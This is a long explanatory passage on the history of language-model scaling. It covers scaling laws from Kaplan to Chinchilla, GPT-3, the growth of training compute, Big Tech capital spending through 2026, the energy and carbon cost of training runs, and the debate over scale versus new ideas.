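N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the dataset, and C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. Each formula applies only when its input is the only limit on performance. The first assumes that the model has plenty of text and trains until the loss stops falling, the second assumes a large model, and the third assumes the best model size for the compute budget. The large constants depend on the vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning, but the exponents show how quickly the loss falls as each input grows.

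| Input | Fall in loss when it doubles | Fall in loss when it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 5% | 16% |
| Tokens of text | 6% | 20% |
| Training compute | 3% | 11% |

Suppose a laboratory has one petaflop/s-day of compute, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT. The third formula predicts a loss of (3.1 × 10⁸)^0.050, or 2.66. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or 0.891, reducing it by 11% to 2.37. Perplexity falls from 14.3 to 10.7. Another tenfold increase in compute brings the loss to 2.11.

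The fit covered eight orders of magnitude in compute and showed no sign of levelling off. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that starting the same model from different random numbers changed the loss by about 0.02, so a gain of 0.29 is much larger than that variation.

The shape of the model had little effect on its loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 layers. The type of network made more difference. LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as transformers did, but were worse at predicting later tokens, where there was more context to use.

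Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a budget. They recommended spending most of any increase on a larger model:

best N ∝ C^0.73 and best D ∝ C^0.27

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". On its estimates, a laboratory with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. It should also stop training early, when the loss is still about 10% above the level the model would eventually reach. This would achieve the same result with 2.7 times as many parameters but 65% less compute than the usual practice of training until the loss was within about 2% of that level.

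### What a predictable 11% is worth

The scaling-law formulas let a laboratory predict roughly how low a larger model's loss will be before paying to train it, though they can't show whether the improvement is worth the price. Spending ten times as much lowers the loss by only 11%, which looks like a poor return. Each further improvement takes more compute, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much.

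A predictable return affects the decision to train a larger model, because other ways to spend the money are less certain. A new design may bring a large gain or none, and nobody can schedule its discovery. A laboratory with a scaling law can train a few small models, draw a line through their results and extend it to predict the loss of the large one. If the small models do worse than the line predicts, engineers can look for the fault before they start the expensive run. Hestness and colleagues had used their curves this way, and found that changing the batch size and learning rate usually closed much of the gap.

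Small differences in loss can matter a good deal in practice. Across the four sizes of GPT-2, word prediction had improved modestly while performance on some tasks had improved much more. But a laboratory cannot use a formula for loss to predict which tasks will improve. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth loss curve might hide changes in what models can do, just as smooth economic growth does not reveal the particular inventions behind it.

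Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI six months before the scaling paper came out, so the published formulas cannot have persuaded it to invest. The formulas did give OpenAI a reason to use much of its new computing power to train one very large language model.

### GPT-3: a hundred times larger

In May 2020, OpenAI described that model, GPT-3, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It had 96 layers and a context of 2,048 tokens, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. The design was almost the same as GPT-2's, though some layers compared each token only with selected others to reduce computation.

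Most of the text came from Common Crawl. The researchers started with 45 TB of compressed text and kept 570 GB, choosing pages that resembled collections they trusted and removing near-duplicates. They added WebText2, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. They sampled more often from the sources they considered best, so training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but used less than half of the Common Crawl text.

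Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens. Training all seven took 516 petaflop/s-days, about 14% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. GPT-3's loss was close to the line through the losses of the smaller models, two orders of magnitude beyond the range of the earlier study. The deviation from the line was too small to establish that the curve was levelling off.

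GPT-3 did many tasks without any change to its parameters. In few-shot tests, the researchers put 10 to 100 worked examples in the model's input, and the model continued the pattern. In zero-shot tests, they gave it no examples.

| Test | GPT-2, zero-shot | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (perplexity, lower is better) | 35.8 | 20.5 | | 35.8 |
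| LAMBADA (final word, %) | 63.2 | 76.2 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage, F1) | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 | over 90 |
| Natural Questions (facts, %) | 4.1 | 14.6 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| TriviaQA (facts, %) | | 64.3 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| SuperGLUE (average) | | | 71.8 | 89.0 |

On LAMBADA, Microsoft's Turing-NLG had beaten Megatron-LM by only 1.5 points with twice as many parameters, and some researchers had concluded that greater scale was "not the path forward". GPT-3 provided evidence against this by beating Turing-NLG by 8 points without examples and by 18 with them. The examples helped partly by showing the model that the answer had to be a single final word, a requirement OpenAI had previously enforced with a filter.

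On other tests, fine-tuning still worked far better. GPT-3 scored only slightly higher than a fine-tuned BERT-large on SuperGLUE, and 17 points below the best fine-tuned system. It did no better than chance at deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and it scored poorly on English school exams.

### A smooth loss and a sudden ability

The loss is a poor guide to particular abilities, such as arithmetic. Given a few examples, GPT-3 answered 80% of three-digit additions and 94% of three-digit subtractions correctly, while the model with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10% of either right. GPT-3 was trained with 13.6 times as much compute, which the formula predicts would lower the loss by only 12%.

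GPT-3 had probably not memorised the answers to the addition problems. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of them and found 17. The model also made mistakes such as failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

The scoring exaggerates the jump, because an answer counts only if every digit is correct. If a model gets each of three digits right 45% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right 9% of the time. At 93% per digit, it succeeds 80% of the time. Going from 45% to 93% is still a large improvement, and nobody could have predicted it from the loss curve. Some abilities did not appear even in the largest model, which could hardly ever restore a word spelled backwards.

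### Catching up with the largest runs

GPT-3 took about 3,800 times as much training compute as GPT, which had used 0.96 petaflop/s-days. That is a doubling every two months, but it mainly reflects OpenAI's move from training language models on a single machine to training them at the scale of the largest projects anywhere, rather than the growth of the whole field. GPT was tiny beside the largest training runs of its day. OpenAI's 2018 survey put AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program from 2017, at more than 1,000 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used less than four times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero and 9.5 times as much as T5.

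The machine for this came from the Microsoft deal. On 19 May 2020, Microsoft announced a supercomputer it had built on Azure exclusively for OpenAI. It had 10,000 GPUs, twice as many as Ilya Sutskever had asked for in 2017. It also had more than 285,000 CPU cores and a network connection of 400 gigabits per second for each GPU server. Microsoft said it would rank among the five most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputers in the world.

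Brown and colleagues trained their models on Nvidia V100 GPUs in part of a "high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft". This was probably the same machine. If all 10,000 GPUs were V100s running at 33% of their peak speed, they could have trained GPT-3 in about nine days. At the 15% utilisation of the largest Megatron-LM run, training would have taken 19 days. Training on only part of the cluster would have taken longer.

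Mistakes were also expensive at this scale. Brown and colleagues had tried to remove test questions from the training text, but a bug left some in, and they could not afford to train the model again. They analysed the overlap instead and found it made little difference to most results. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that one participant in a discussion of GPT-3 compared such models to particle-accelerator experiments, because both need many people with different skills.

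### Too many parameters for the text

Several laboratories followed OpenAI with even larger models, most of them also trained on about 300 billion tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that this was the wrong way to divide compute between model size and training data. The researchers, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

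They estimated the best division in three ways. They first trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and recorded which had the lowest loss for each amount of compute. They then fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes with each, and found the size at which the loss was lowest. Finally they fitted one formula to all the results:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little training. The best division of compute between parameters and training balances these two penalties.

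The three methods found that the best model size grows with compute, C, as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46, compared with C^0.73 in OpenAI's study. Model size and the amount of training text should therefore grow at about the same rate, each becoming about 3.2 times larger with ten times the compute. The third estimate's range of uncertainty, 0.454 to 0.455, is surprisingly narrow for a few hundred runs, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed the data to re-examine such ranges. The other two methods also support the main conclusion, and Hoffmann and colleagues got similar results from the C4 collection and from computer code.

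To test this conclusion at full size, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also did better on 58 of 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests. In 2021, forecasters had expected the best MMLU score in June 2023 to be 63.4%, which Chinchilla passed more than a year early.

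Chinchilla also had a different optimiser and a slightly different vocabulary, so the division of compute may not explain the whole gain. The researchers had only these two runs at large scale. But the gain was large, and a model a quarter of the size costs much less to use.

The table divides the tokens processed in training, including repeats, by the number of parameters.

| Model | Year | Parameters (billion) | Tokens (billion) | Tokens per parameter |
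|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2018 | 0.117 | about 120 | 1,000 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 | 131 (estimate) | 85 |
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 8.3 | 157 | 19 |
| T5 | 2019 | 11 | 1,000 | 91 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 | 300 | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2022 | 530 | 270 | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |

By this measure, the models of 2018 and 2019 were not too large for the training they received. Megatron-LM happened to match Chinchilla's ratio of training tokens to parameters almost exactly. The comparison is loose for GPT, because it went through the same books 100 times, while Hoffmann and colleagues never repeated their text. The criticism that models were too large for their training applies to GPT-3 and the models that followed it. Brown and colleagues wrote that they had used the scaling laws to train much larger models on far fewer tokens than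 usual.

OpenAI made GPT-3 smaller than its own 2020 formula suggested. For GPT-3's training compute, the formula recommends about 300 billion to 500 billion parameters, depending on the batch size. Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters gives about 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens.

### What went wrong and what survived

Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate. Engineers usually lower it gradually over a run, and much of the final improvement comes as it approaches its lowest value. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule length for nearly all their models and measured performance partway through. A model in the middle of a long run performs worse than one that has finished a shorter run, because its learning rate is still high, so these measurements made short training look less effective than it was.

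This mattered most for small compute budgets, where it made large models with little training look worse than they were, and so made the best size look smaller than it was. The estimates for larger budgets were more accurate, so the best size seemed to rise more steeply with compute than it does. Kaplan and colleagues had tried other schedules, but compared them mainly at the end of training, where the choice made little difference.

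Many of OpenAI's models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the relationship bends slightly as models grow. Leaving embeddings out of the parameter count probably added to the error. A model with two layers and 128 numbers per token has about 390,000 parameters by OpenAI's count, but its embedding table holds another 6.4 million. In the largest GPT-2, the table adds only about 5%. Because embeddings make up a smaller share of larger models, leaving them out makes model size appear to increase faster than it does.

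Kaplan and colleagues had found that their own formulas for compute and data contradicted each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, because a model trained on so little text could not reach the loss that the compute formula predicted. They thought this point was many orders of magnitude away, but four months later GPT-3 used more than a third of that compute. If the amount of text grows with compute as C^0.50, as Hoffmann and colleagues advised, the loss predicted by the data formula falls as C^(−0.048). This is almost the same rate as in the compute formula, so the conflict nearly disappears.

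The error was therefore in how to divide a compute budget. Loss still fell predictably as the budget grew, and the advice to stop training large models before their loss had fallen as far as it could still held. DeepMind's researchers relied on the same predictability when they chose Chinchilla's size from runs that used less than a hundredth of the compute.

The correction meant that a laboratory needed much more text to train a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, some 70 times as much text as OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Training it would also take more than 200 times as much compute as training Gopher.

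### The curves in 2025 and 2026

Chinchilla's ratio is still the usual starting point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts it at about 20 tokens per parameter, but stresses that it minimises only the loss for a fixed training budget. Developers now often train small models on far more text than the ratio suggests because a small model is cheaper to run once trained, as the T5 paper had noted.

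A model with N parameters takes about 2N operations to read or generate a token, and about 6N to train on one. Once the model has processed about three times as many tokens in use as it was trained on, its use has taken more compute than its training. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so it reaches that point at about 4.2 trillion.

Andrej Karpathy's GPT-2-level model of January 2026 was trained on about 12 tokens per parameter, much closer to Chinchilla's ratio than to GPT-3's. But the model had under a billion parameters, and Karpathy was aiming for a test score rather than the lowest loss.

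Researchers are still examining the formulas. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examines DeepMind's rule, and *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) considers how a model's design affects the slope, which Baidu's researchers had been unable to change in 2017. Outsiders find it harder to judge whether the largest models still follow the curves, because most of their developers no longer publish parameter counts, token counts and losses.

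## How fast computing, spending and energy use grew, and who could keep up

In 2018 outsiders could usually work out how much computation a leading AI system had needed from the paper that described it. *AI and compute* (OpenAI, 2018) did this for 15 systems, and OpenAI reused the survey's methods for GPT a month later. Since then the largest training runs have grown from something a university could afford to something only a few companies can, and those companies have largely stopped publishing the figures.

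### 300,000 times as much compute in five years

OpenAI chose well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate how much. The oldest was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which trained on two gaming GPUs for five or six days and used about 0.006 petaflop/s-days. The largest, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days. This was over 300,000 times as much, or 18 doublings in a little over five years. The trend line OpenAI fitted to its data doubled every 3.4 months. If compute had doubled every two years, the rate OpenAI used for Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold over the same period.

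Faster chips contributed less to this growth than the use of more chips. Until 2014 most of the systems used one to eight GPUs, and for the next two years ten to a hundred. Then very large batches, Google's TPUs and faster connections let researchers use far more chips for one system, and their employers were willing to pay for them.

OpenAI expected cost to end the trend eventually, but thought it would be a mistake to count on that happening soon. The hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars to buy, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware of all kinds.

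### Why a later count found slower growth

Sevilla and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2022 with 123 systems, the oldest from 1952. The table shows how much the choice of doubling time matters.

| Systems | Doubling time (months) | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, 1952 to 2010 | 21.3 | 1.5 × | 7 × |
| OpenAI, 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 | 11.5 × | 205,000 × |
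| Sevilla and colleagues, 2010 to 2022, ordinary systems | 5.7 | 4.3 × | 1,500 × |
| Sevilla and colleagues, late 2015 to 2022, largest systems | 9.9 | 2.3 × | 67 × |

Sevilla and colleagues, using a larger collection of models, found that training compute doubled every 3.7 months from AlexNet to the end of 2017, so OpenAI had not miscalculated. Growth slowed afterwards.

They think OpenAI fitted one trend line to two different groups of systems. From late 2015 a few companies, starting with DeepMind and its first AlphaGo, trained systems with about a hundred times as much compute as everyone else. A line that starts among the smaller systems and ends among the largest treats the jump between them as steady growth. When the groups are separated, the doubling time of training compute for ordinary systems barely changed, from 4.5 months before the end of 2017 to 4.2 months after it, while for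 the largest systems it rose from 3 months to 8.7.

Treating the large systems as a separate group is debatable. Sevilla and colleagues picked them out by eye, then found a statistical threshold that fitted their choice. The group has only 16 systems, and the two biggest AlphaGo programs strongly affect the result. Among systems that set a new record for compute after 2015, the doubling time is about a year with those two programs and seven and a half months without them.

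The 3.4-month doubling trend had already ended when OpenAI published it. Sevilla and colleagues cite Alex Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much computing as AlphaGo Zero. Had OpenAI's trend continued between the two models, GPT-3 would have used more than 500 times as much.

### Carey's deadline

The trend looked impossible to sustain even before anyone knew that it had ended. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out when it would become unaffordable. He took a doubling time of 3.5 months, which means ten times as much compute each year. The price of computing was falling much more slowly, by a factor of ten every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. The time left is then

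years left = (years for a tenfold rise in cost) × log₁₀(highest affordable cost / present cost)

Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary runs. He supposed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly what Amazon or Google spent on all research and development in a year. That is 2,000 times as much, and log₁₀(2,000) is 3.3, so companies could keep up for about 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government might spend 1% of national income, or $200 billion, which would extend the trend to five or six years. If new hardware also made computing a thousand times cheaper, it could last ten. (A slip in Carey's formula makes these periods slightly too long, by less than 10%.)

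He also calculated that, on this basis, the largest experiments would reach about 13 million petaflop/s-days by early 2022, as companies reached their limit. Megatron-Turing NLG, one of the largest language models of that time, used about 9,900 by the 6ND rule, which is 1,300 times less.

Carey was right that the trend would end, but companies did not run out of money. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, its reported training cost of $100 million was 0.5% of his spending limit for a company. Carey had called his dates upper bounds. Greg Brockman of OpenAI was more confident, and Carey quotes him telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that the growth would continue for five years with existing hardware technologies. That growth would have taken the largest training run to about 270 million petaflop/s-days by mid-2023, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 240,000.

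The trend probably ended early because much of the growth up to 2017 could happen only once. Researchers who had trained on a few GPUs learned to use hundreds or thousands that their companies already owned or could easily rent. After that, each doubling required buying and connecting more chips, or waiting for better ones.

### Compute since GPT-3

Growth then settled near the pace that Sevilla and colleagues had found for ordinary systems. Epoch AI used incomplete information to estimate the figures for GPT-4 and for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

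| Model | Date | Training compute (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | June 2018 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 14 to 31 |
| T5 | October 2019 | 470 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3,640 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 240,000 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5.8 million |

Compute doubled about every 5.8 months between GPT-3 and Grok 4. Even so, Grok 4 used less than half the compute that Carey's projection implied for early 2022.

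A laboratory's newest model is no longer always the one trained with the most compute. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI had built GPT-4.5 by scaling up pre-training. For GPT-5 it seems to have put more effort into the training that follows, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. At that point, this later training brought larger gains for the money, and it could start from a smaller pre-trained model. Epoch AI did not expect the decline in compute to last, since OpenAI was still adding chips and could scale up the later training too.

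For the leading closed models of 2026 there are no good public estimates, so nobody outside can say whether the six-month doubling has continued.

The hardware is somewhat easier to track than the training runs. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports measurements for GPT-3 obtained from OpenAI. The model trained for 14.8 days on 10,000 V100 GPUs at just under 20% utilisation. Each GPU, with its share of the server around it, drew 330 watts, and cooling and other overheads added 10%, so the cluster needed about 3.6 megawatts. In 2025 xAI said it had trained Grok 4 on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. If all of these were H100s running at their rated 700 watts, the chips alone would draw 140 megawatts, almost 40 times as much as GPT-3's entire cluster.

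### $2.5 billion a day

Capital spending, the money companies put into buildings and equipment, is a rougher guide than training compute, but listed companies have to report it every quarter. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the results of the four largest spenders for July to September 2026, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives the figure for Microsoft.

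| Company | July to September 2026 ($ billion) | Expected for all of 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 51.4 | 195 to 205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 135 to 145 |
| Total | 210 | 720 to 740 |

The quarterly total was 84% higher than a year earlier, and the yearly total will be nearly three times what the same companies spent in 2024. Together with Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI and others, they spent $230.4 billion in the latest quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. That is about $2.5 billion a day, so the five companies spend as much every ten hours as Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019.

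These sums cover much more than training models. Amazon's include warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the quarter's spending. Alphabet spent about 65% of its technical infrastructure money on servers and networks, which it expects to use for six years, and the rest on data centres. Most of the new machines will run models for customers, or train them for other companies. Amazon's budget for 2026 is larger than the $200 billion that Carey thought only a government could find, but he meant that sum for a single experiment, and nobody has spent close to that on one.

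The companies are starting to find the spending hard to cover. The four's combined free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, and in the latest quarter it was negative for all but Microsoft. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the year. Oracle, the smallest of the five, plans to raise about $40 billion in debt and shares, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*.

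The credit-rating agency Moody's expects these five companies and CoreWeave, a smaller firm that rents out GPUs, to spend over $800 billion in 2026 and possibly more than $1 trillion in 2027. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* reports that the six generated $644 billion after dividends in the year to June. The five larger ones had adjusted debts of about $770 billion and other commitments of $2.8 trillion, most of which do not count as debt. About $1 trillion of those commitments was for data-centre leases that had not yet begun. In 2018 OpenAI had cited the world's total hardware budget of $1 trillion a year to show how far away the absolute limits were.

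Forecasters disagree about how quickly spending will grow. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce expects spending by nine companies, including ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu in China, to rise by 106% to $957 billion in 2026 and by another 60% in 2027. Báo Mới's *Chi tiêu cho AI của các tập đoàn công nghệ lớn* reports that Moody's expects growth to slow as investors ask for returns. In a November Bank of America survey cited by PYMNTS, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a cut within six months. But Amazon and Alphabet had both just told investors that they would spend considerably more in 2027.

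Besides money, shortages and delays limit growth. Manufacturers have already sold almost all the memory for AI systems that they will make in 2027 and 2028. Connecting to the electricity grid can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe. Microsoft lowered its plan for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late, though its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply.

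### Measuring the energy of a training run

The best-known early figures on energy come from the 2019 paper by Strubell and colleagues that also made the $43,000 estimate for GPT-2 widely known. They trained several models for up to a day each and repeatedly read the power that the processors and memory were drawing. They multiplied the average by the training time in the original papers, then by 1.58 to allow for cooling and other overheads in a typical data centre:

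energy (kWh) = 1.58 × hours × power (watts) / 1,000

"Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP" estimated that training BERT-base took 1,507 kWh, including data-centre overhead. The training ran for 79 hours on 64 GPUs that together drew about 12,000 watts. At the American average of 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, this produced 1,438 pounds (about 650 kilograms), which the paper compared to one passenger's flight across America.

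Strubell and colleagues' most widely quoted estimate was 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of emissions, about as much as five cars emit in their lifetimes, fuel included. It was for a neural architecture search, in which a program tries out thousands of network designs. Google researchers had used one to find the Evolved Transformer, a slightly better design for translation. Strubell and colleagues took the number of training steps from Google's paper and assumed that every step was spent training a full-size model.

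Patterson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, replied two years later that the search had produced 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than estimated. To save time, the program had tested its designs on a small stand-in task, and the researchers had enlarged only the best ones. The estimate missed this, which made it 18.7 times too high even for an organisation with ordinary equipment. The remaining factor of about five came from Google's more efficient chips and data centre. Patterson and colleagues conceded that it was not obvious from the original paper that the search had used a smaller task. They also complained that the press had reported the search's emissions as those of training one model, although researchers run such a search once and then reuse the design.

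The correction does not apply to the rest of the 2019 paper. Strubell and colleagues had estimated that one training run of the larger 2017 transformer used 201 kWh on the same type of GPU. Patterson and colleagues calculated 316 kWh for an average American data centre, so this earlier estimate was too low. The same training took 40 kWh on Google's TPU v2 chips.

The reply also contained figures for newer models. Strubell and colleagues had estimated the cost of training GPT-2 but not the energy used, because Google had not published the power use of its TPUs. Based on the later measurements, 128 chips drawing 283 watts each, with 10% overhead, would have used about 6.7 megawatt-hours (MWh) in a week.

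| Run | Energy (MWh) | Carbon dioxide (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture search, 2019 estimate | 656 | 284 |
| Architecture search, corrected | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| GPT-2 (estimate) | 6.7 | |
| T5, largest model | 86 | 47 |
| GPT-3 | 1,287 | 552 |

Strubell and colleagues' estimate of the carbon dioxide produced by the search was mistaken, but it was not absurd as a warning about where training was heading. A year after they published it, a single real training run had produced nearly twice as much as they had estimated.

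A second paper by Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), argued that good practice could cut the energy used in training by a factor of up to 100 and the emissions by up to 1,000, and that total emissions from training would fall if the whole field adopted it. Engineers did make training more efficient, but laboratories used the savings to train larger models. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took roughly 300,000 MWh of electricity, more than 200 times as much as GPT-3. Grok 4 needed about 1,600 times as much arithmetic, so each operation took about a seventh of the energy.

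### Electricity for all data centres

Even a run of that size uses little electricity compared with all data centres together. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in April 2025 that data centres had consumed about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. Training GPT-3 took about 1/320,000 of that amount. Data centres also store files, stream films and run ordinary business software, so only part of the total is for AI. Patterson and colleagues cite estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that 80% to 90% of AI work was running finished models rather than training them.

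Data centres' total energy use grew very little for most of the 2010s. Patterson and colleagues cite research in which the capacity of the world's data centres rose by 550% from 2010 while their energy use rose by only 6%, because companies moved their computing to efficient cloud data centres. Growth has since sped up. The IEA estimated that consumption had been growing by about 12% a year and forecast that it would more than double to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, slightly more than Japan uses today. The agency published this forecast before companies announced most of their spending for 2026.

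### Red AI and green AI

Several researchers saw by 2019 that larger training runs would shut out most of their colleagues. Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, wrote that nobody could reproduce the best results of BERT-large or XLNet on a single GPU. They called research that buys better accuracy with massive computing "Red AI", and described its cost with a simple proportion:

cost of a result ∝ E × D × H

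E is the computation needed to process one example, D is the number of examples and H is the number of experiments needed to find good settings. Doubling all three multiplies the total computation by eight. Schwartz and colleagues thought research that scales up these quantities was valuable but too dominant. In a sample of 60 papers from three leading conferences, between 75% and 90% of the papers from each conference aimed mainly at accuracy. The share claiming an improvement in efficiency was only 10% at one conference and 20% at another.

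"Green AI" proposed that every paper report the total number of operations used to produce its results, because that number does not depend on the chip or the local power station. It also wanted reviewers to give credit for efficiency, so that an "inspired undergraduate with a laptop" could write a first-rate paper. These changes would help small groups to publish but not to train the best models, because a company can adopt an efficient method as soon as it appears and use it with a much larger budget.

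Strubell and colleagues proposed instead that governments pay for a shared academic cloud. Most of the models they had examined came from outside universities. They feared that academics with good ideas would be unable to test them, and that money would keep going to groups that already had it. Buying the GPUs for their own six-month project would have cost about $145,000, half the price of renting them on demand, and other projects could have used them afterwards. In a 2019 addendum to its survey, OpenAI also asked policymakers to consider more funding for academic research.

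The gap between companies and universities still grew. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models had risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Even Microsoft had fallen behind, needing six months to copy BERT, but it could afford to catch up.

Public computing has grown a lot since then, though from a low base. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose training data and methods are also public. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, its training took about 73,000 petaflop/s-days, 20 times as much as GPT-3's and about an eightieth of Grok 4's. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with over 5,000 GPUs, the same summer. In the United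 States, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million in money and equipment for open models from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, an amount the five largest companies spend in an hour and a half at the rate of late 2026.

Universities that cannot train such models can still download them. Several companies, many of them Chinese, publish the parameters of models that are close to the best, and a researcher with a few GPUs can fine-tune one or examine how it works. The cost of reaching a given level of ability also keeps falling, and matching GPT-2 now costs less than a textbook. Neither published parameters nor falling costs allow an outsider to repeat the pre-training of a leading model with different text or a different design. Most companies that release parameters do not release the training text, and they can stop releasing new models at any time.

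## Whether scale or new ideas produced the progress

OpenAI used about 3,800 times as much training compute for GPT-3 as for GPT and hardly changed the model's design, so scale appears to have caused the progress between 2018 and 2020. But both models were transformers, a new idea that eight researchers had developed on a machine with eight GPUs. People in the field were already arguing about the roles of computing and ideas in 2019, and several groups have since tried to measure how much each contributed.

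### "The Bitter Lesson" and its critics

Richard Sutton, known for his work on programs that learn from rewards (reinforcement learning), made the best-known argument for computing in *The Bitter Lesson* on 13 March 2019, a month after GPT-2. Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He thought researchers usually plan as if the computing available to them were fixed, so they try to improve a system by building in what people know about the problem. This helps at first, but the gains level off. Meanwhile computing gets cheaper, and a simpler method that can use more of it takes the lead.

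In Sutton's first example, chess, most researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features replaced methods that used features designed by people.

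Ideas still matter in Sutton's argument. He recommended two kinds of method, search and learning, and somebody has to invent versions of them that keep improving as computing power grows. The transformer is a good example, because its designers removed the built-in assumption that a program must read words in order.

Sutton's explanation fits language models less well. He attributed the success of general methods to the falling cost of computing, but OpenAI used about 600 times as many GPU-days for GPT-3 as for GPT, and each GPU did only about six times as much work per day. Most of the increase in computing came from using more chips, which required more money.

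Six days later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a reply, *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people had structured the image networks of the time to recognise an object anywhere in a picture. A network that had to learn this from examples would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the architecture, the training routine and the training data. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to say that such systems succeed without human knowledge, because the human work has only moved elsewhere.

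Brooks also objected to the amount of data and computing required. People can learn from a handful of examples, while some datasets had billions, and only very large companies could afford the computing. He did not think this was sustainable, especially as chips were improving more slowly. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, also replied in 2019, arguing that researchers can rely on data where there is enough of it but must otherwise build in knowledge.

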